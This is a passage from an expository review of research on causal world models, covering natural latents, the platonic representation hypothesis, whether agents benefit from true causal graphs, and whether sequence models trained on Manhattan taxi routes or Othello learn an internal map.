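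They prove that the first agent has its guarantee if and only if its variable also satisfies a condition called redundancy, which means that we could work out the variable from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. They call a variable that satisfies both conditions a natural latent. Any variable that explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ must contain the information they share, so the other agent's variable must contain it. Conversely, the other agent could use either X₁ or X₂ as its hidden variable, so the first agent has a guarantee only if we could work out its variable from each of them.

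Pressure is not a natural latent between a single barometer and the weather. It explains why low readings go with storms, but the needle is wrong on 10% of days, so we can't work out the pressure from the needle alone. A sailor could treat the needle's position as his basic variable and make all the same predictions as a meteorologist, who couldn't translate "pressure" into the sailor's terms. Suppose instead that there are two rows of 51 barometers each, with independent faults. The majority reading in either row almost always shows the true pressure, so pressure is approximately a natural latent between the rows. Any variable the sailor uses to explain why the rows agree must nearly determine the pressure. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the temperature of a gas, which we can measure from any sizeable part of the gas.

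The theorem allows for small errors in mediation and redundancy, but not for every small difference between the agents' predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post, describes a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, while another is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence would change either agent's mind. The first agent's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while the second agent's is empty. Readers replied that these agents have very different beliefs about the channel, and that similar experience might not produce such a pair. The post also proves that one way of constructing natural latents limits the mismatch, although the limit loosens as the number of variables grows.

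Natural latents also don't determine a causal graph. Pressure explains the connection between needle and storm equally well in the true model, where it drives both, and in a false model where the needle drives the pressure and the pressure drives the storm. The meteorologist and the sailor could therefore share a concept of pressure but disagree about whether holding the needle up prevents storms.

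### The platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks approach a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they have different designs or learn from different kinds of data. The main evidence is that more capable image and language models arrange items more similarly. Researchers can measure this by finding each item's nearest neighbours in both models and counting how many the models have in common.

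Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that two artefacts inflate such comparisons. Larger models represent each item with more numbers, which can raise similarity scores even between unrelated representations. They also have more layers, and researchers often report the highest score among all pairs of layers. Two 20-layer models have 400 such pairs, while two 80-layer models have 6,400. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each score with those they got after shuffling the items.

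After the correction, measures of overall similarity mostly stopped rising with model size, but the overlap in nearest neighbours still rose. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that models increasingly match in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are. For example, one model might place a cat, a dog, a car and a lorry at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, and another at 0, 1, 3 and 4. Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but the gap between animals and vehicles is 9 in one and 2 in the other.

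Gröger and colleagues describe their result as a refinement of the hypothesis, but their finding against global convergence is now in doubt. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting the best score over all layers can itself remove the rise in overall similarity. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that learning produces the similarity. Among language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, those with random weights were more alike than trained ones. The trained models were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data. A high similarity score therefore needn't reflect anything a model has learned, but this result doesn't by itself explain why larger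 models agree more about neighbours.

Comparisons with brains help to rule out shared architecture as the reason different learners converge. Nayebi cites studies in which artificial networks came to resemble the visual, auditory and language areas of brains, and reports that the resemblance tends to grow as tasks become more general. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes checking whether the factors that supposedly drive convergence between models, such as scale and training, also predict resemblance to brains. But people and networks that recognise the same objects and predict the same sentences share tasks as well as a world, so the shared tasks could explain the resemblance.

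### Shared world, shared tasks or shared data

Agreement between learners is a correlation, and several shared causes can produce it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence alone doesn't show that models are recovering the structure of reality, and suggests analysing representations in terms of the tasks they are used for.

Shared data can even make learners agree on a mistake. Many models could learn from the previous barometer keeper's log, which leaves out the pressure, and all choose the same two variables and conclude that pushing the needle causes storms.

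Agreement between learners is better evidence about the world when they have different data, tasks and actions. If a physicist, a cook and a thermostat designer all end up using temperature as a variable, the best explanation is probably that many parts of the world carry the same information about it. Image and language models provide some evidence of this kind, but people choose what to photograph and write about, and they tend to choose the same things.

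Learners that use different variables may still share a causal structure. The heater robot and the boiler robot, for example, operate in the same house, and each can translate everything it has learned into the other's variables. To test whether two learners have captured the same causal structure, we could intervene on one learner's variable, translate the intervention into the other's terms and check whether the second learner predicts the result. Counting shared neighbours can't replace this test, because it compares how the models arrange items without changing anything in the world.

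## Do learned world models work better when their causal graph is the true one?

This question can be tested in a simulated world, because its programmer knows the true graph. Researchers can measure how close a model's graph is to the true one, how well the model predicts what happens next, and how well an agent plans with it. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. The barometer robot with the reversed arrow predicted and planned perfectly within its own job, and the planner with a perfect simulator failed when it had the wrong list of actions. Most experiments measure only one or two of the three.

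### Agents that receive the true graph

Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, studied language-model agents that coordinate several modules, such as a shop's payment and delivery services. If shipments usually follow payment updates in the log, such an agent could mistake correlation for causation, as the barometer keeper could, when a hidden event such as a stock check triggers both.

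They first tested prediction in a synthetic causal model with a hidden influence of adjustable strength. Without the hidden influence, the mean squared error was 0.043 for a model learned from observed sequences and 0.040 for a model with the true graph. At full strength, the learned model's error rose to 16.3, while the other's stayed at 0.040. So the true graph greatly reduces prediction error when the data contain strong hidden common causes. As Schulte and Poupart argued, an agent that learns from its own actions usually avoids such data, so the benefit should go mainly to agents that learn from others' records.

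The results for planning were less clear. Song and Cai compared their method, CausalCompose, with several kinds of agent on ALFWorld, a simulated household with 134 tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. CausalCompose infers arrows between modules from the responses that follow each module's actions.

| Share of tasks completed | Household | Shop | Airline |
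|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| Model of observed sequences | 37.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| True graph | 42.5% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| CausalCompose | 49.6% | 54.9% | 39.1% |

In the household setting, the agent with the true graph completed 57 tasks and the agent with no world model completed 56. In the airline setting, the agent with the true graph did worse than the one with a model of observed sequences. CausalCompose, which uses a discovered graph, did best in every setting, but it also checks each proposed action against the graph and compares the result with its prediction. Its lead therefore doesn't show that a discovered graph is better than the true one.

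Another test, APIBank, comes closer to comparing the graphs themselves. Success rose from 3.6% with observed sequences to 4.6% with a discovered graph and 5.7% with the true graph. One would expect this order if more accurate graphs helped, but the percentages would fit 7, 9 and 11 successes in 194 attempts, so each gain may be only two successes. On τ-bench, agents succeeded 45% of the time with either the true graph or a discovered one. Highlighting the current goal, without changing the graphs, raised success to 75% with the true graph and 60% with the discovered one.

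Song and Cai warn readers to treat results without confidence intervals as "targeted diagnostic comparisons", not precise rankings. Many of the τ-bench scores are multiples of 1/21, which suggests samples of about 21 tasks. If so, the agent with the true graph solved three more tasks in the shop than the agent with no world model.

Their theory has a gap too. In the formal version of CausalCompose, the agent keeps an arrow if at least one of N trials shows the expected response. If each trial detects a real influence with probability at least p, the chance of missing any of E true arrows is at most

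E × e^(−Np)

For ten arrows, 20 trials and p = 0.25, this is about 7%. But the same rule would keep a false arrow after a single coincidence, and the theorem doesn't limit the number of false arrows in the graph.

### Why better graphs came with better predictions

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) compared graphs of varying quality on a much larger scale. The data came from simulated agents that had to open two doors in the right order, reach goals without colliding, or pass each other in a narrow corridor. The agents followed an expert policy but mixed in a proportion σ of random actions, which ranged from almost none to almost all.

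An algorithm inferred a causal graph from each dataset. Five kinds of model used this graph to weight their inputs, and a sixth kind received no graph. Ghosh measured each graph's distance from the true one and each model's error in predicting the next state. The hardest test used an adversarial policy that behaved very differently from the agents in the training data. The study did not test the models in planning.

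When Ghosh pooled all 1,240 runs, which used 295 datasets, the models with worse graphs made better predictions. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when somebody combines the groups. With invented numbers:

| | Graph error | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Doors, first run | 1 | 10 |
| Doors, second run | 2 | 12 |
| Corridor, first run | 5 | 1 |
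| Corridor, second run | 6 | 2 |

Within each task, the run with the less accurate graph also makes less accurate predictions, but this pattern reverses when all four runs are compared together, because the corridor task has larger graph errors and smaller prediction errors than the doors task. Ghosh's real tasks differed about tenfold in both number of variables and size of errors.

Ghosh then measured the correlation within groups of comparable runs. Under the adversarial policy it was +0.59, so better graphs now went with better predictions. This doesn't show that a truer graph improves a model, because the correlation also appeared in the control models, which never received a graph and so couldn't be affected by its quality. Their errors had a correlation of +0.69 with those of the graphs inferred from the same data.

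Ghosh argues that graph error and prediction error are correlated because random actions reduce both. More randomness went with lower graph error (a correlation of −0.75) and lower prediction error (−0.48). With the amount of randomness, σ, held fixed, the correlation between the two errors fell from +0.59 to −0.01. The original correlation therefore comes from the randomness of the actions rather than from any effect of graph quality on prediction. However, Ghosh also says that each group already contained runs with a single value of σ, in which case differences in σ couldn't have produced a correlation within a group. The result with σ held fixed doesn't depend on this detail.

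These results are consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent needs causal knowledge to adapt to every change, because a model that receives no graph can still learn in its weights which variables affect which. There was also little room for the graphs to help. In the two-door task, they left 21 or 22 of the 29 inputs open. They could only turn an input up or down for all predictions at once, whereas the true graph specifies which inputs matter for each prediction.

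Ghosh also corrupted the graphs without changing the data. Errors rose in all six groups of environments, by median factors of 1.16 to 17.9. A false graph can therefore increase errors substantially even where an accurate one is no better than having no graph.

The graph did help in some altered versions of the two-door room. The ratios below compare the main graph-using model with the one without a graph, when the agents could see only part of the state. A ratio below 1 means the graph-using model did better.

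| Change to the room | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|
| The room is longer | 0.53 |
| Walking into a wall leads to the opposite side | 1.03 |
| The open door is now shut and the shut one open | 0.007 |

In the longer room, the model with the graph did better in the part that the training data had covered, but it did worse when the agents could see everything. With the swapped doors, neither model predicted the doors correctly, and the ratio covers only predictions about the agents. The unfamiliar door values disturbed those predictions in the model without a graph but not in the model with one. A causal graph should help in this way when something changes one variable, because it shows which predictions can stay the same. It can't help when the rule for moving changes, because it records which variables influence which others but not the rule.

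### A different graph for each context

Pushing a door opens it if it's unlocked and does nothing if it's locked. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, represent such cases with a meta-causal graph, which has two parts:

- a causal subgraph for each context, such as one with the arrow push → open and one without it
- a function that looks at the current state and selects the subgraph that applies.

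The agent learns both parts together. A neural network turns each state into a list of numbers and assigns the state to the nearest of several learned prototypes, each with its own subgraph. The agent earns a curiosity reward for visiting states where it is unsure about the arrows. It then changes one variable at a time to see which others change.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent can recover the true contexts, apart from their labels, if a graph learned from mixed data contains every arrow from every context. Merging two contexts then adds unnecessary arrows, so a learner that penalizes extra arrows will keep the contexts separate. To find an arrow's direction, the agent needs an intervention on exactly one of the two variables the arrow connects.

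One of their test environments, Chemical, has ten objects that can each take five colours. Changing one object's colour can change the colours of others. In one version, a sparse fork-shaped graph applies when the first object is red, and a fully connected graph applies otherwise. The researchers added noise to some objects and measured both prediction and planning, using the same planning algorithm for every model. With two noisy objects, the averages over eight runs were:

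| | Correct predictions | Reward from planning |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' agent | 63% | 14.7 |
| FCDL, an earlier method with several graphs | 58% | 14.0 |
| CDL, a method with one fixed graph | 36% | 9.4 |
| Ordinary neural network | 31% | 6.5 |

The difference between the first two methods could easily be due to chance, because results varied by 10 to 14 percentage points between runs. Both did far better than the fixed graph. With six noisy objects, the new agent's lead over the fixed graph narrowed to 8 percentage points (50% against 42%). Zhao and colleagues checked the learned graphs by comparing pictures of them with pictures of the true ones, which doesn't measure how closely graph accuracy is related to plan quality.

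We can often rewrite a meta-causal graph as one ordinary graph with an extra variable, so it need not count against a single causal structure. For the door, that graph is push → open ← lock, with the rule that a push works only if the lock is open. In Chemical we don't need the extra variable, because the first object's colour is already in the model. The fully connected graph already contains the fork's arrows, so we only have to give them probabilities that depend on that colour. Zhao and colleagues assume that the underlying meta-causal graph never changes, and that causes only appear to shift because an agent sees a small part of the world at a time.

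The separate subgraphs still have a practical advantage. The agent can use them to identify which objects to ignore in the current context, so noise in those objects doesn't spoil its predictions. A single graph can contain the same information in its probabilities, but a learner that records only the arrows will lose it.

Rewriting the smaller graphs as one larger graph is harder when an arrow reverses between contexts, as it does between pressure and volume in the gas cylinder. The larger graph can keep every prediction of the smaller ones but not their opposite arrows, as with Ann's and Ben's models. The agent could also fail to find the contexts if it can't see what distinguishes them, such as a lock hidden inside the door.

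### Does a good navigator have a map?

Many capable models, including most sequence models, have no explicit causal graph to compare with the true one, so researchers have to infer what a model has learned about the world from its behaviour or internal activity.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained such models on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, without giving them a map. A street map is a simple transition kernel, since it gives the next intersection for each current intersection and turn. Almost 100% of the turns the models predicted were legal. A model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

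A model's ability to make legal moves is weak evidence that it has learned the true street map or the rules of a game. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs tall, a player who picks columns at random without looking at the board will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. They therefore used two tests of longer continuations. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The distinction test checks whether the model finds the continuations that are possible from one situation but not from another.

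| Training data | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid journeys with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| A perfect map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

In the last column, the researchers replaced each of the model's turns with a random legal one 10% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes planned well only on the kind of route it had learned. As in Ghosh's experiments, more random movement in the training data made the model cope better with unexpected situations.

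Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's directions implied. Even for the model trained on random walks, the map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When the researchers added random mistakes to correct directions at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's errors came from an incoherent map rather than random mistakes. Despite its incoherent map, this model still completed 97% of journeys when half its turns were replaced at random.

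*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a later analysis of the same model's internal workings, reports a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan. A map drawn from the model's directions may therefore look wrong because the model loses track of its position on a good map. The directions alone can't distinguish this from an error in the internal map. The finding covers only the model trained on random walks, so the one trained on shortest routes may still lack a good map.

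Finding a map inside a model also doesn't show that the model uses it. Researchers can test this by changing the internal representation and checking how the output changes. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes earlier such experiments on a model trained on the board game Othello, in which changes to the model's internal board controlled its moves. But the training data mattered here too. In tests by Vafa and colleagues, an Othello model trained on artificial games did well, while one trained on championship games usually failed to recognise that two openings led to the same position.

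Average scores can also hide rare failures. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes searching for sequences that make a model produce an illegal move, and its method works for more complicated worlds than Vafa and colleagues' tests do. The method checks only whether everything the model produces is legal, not whether the model can produce every legal move, so a navigation model that only ever produced one valid route would pass.

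Language models can write their world models as code, so that the models' structure isn't hidden. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) compared such models of nine games with reference versions. Five language models attempted each game three times, and 134 of the 135 results passed the validity checks. Only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference. The average structural score was 0.37 out of 1, mostly because the language models added structure that the reference didn't contain.

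The models with these low scores weren't necessarily wrong. When all five language models departed from the reference on the same game, the game probably allowed several reasonable descriptions, according to the paper. The validity checks can't confirm this, because a model can pass them and still misdescribe the game.
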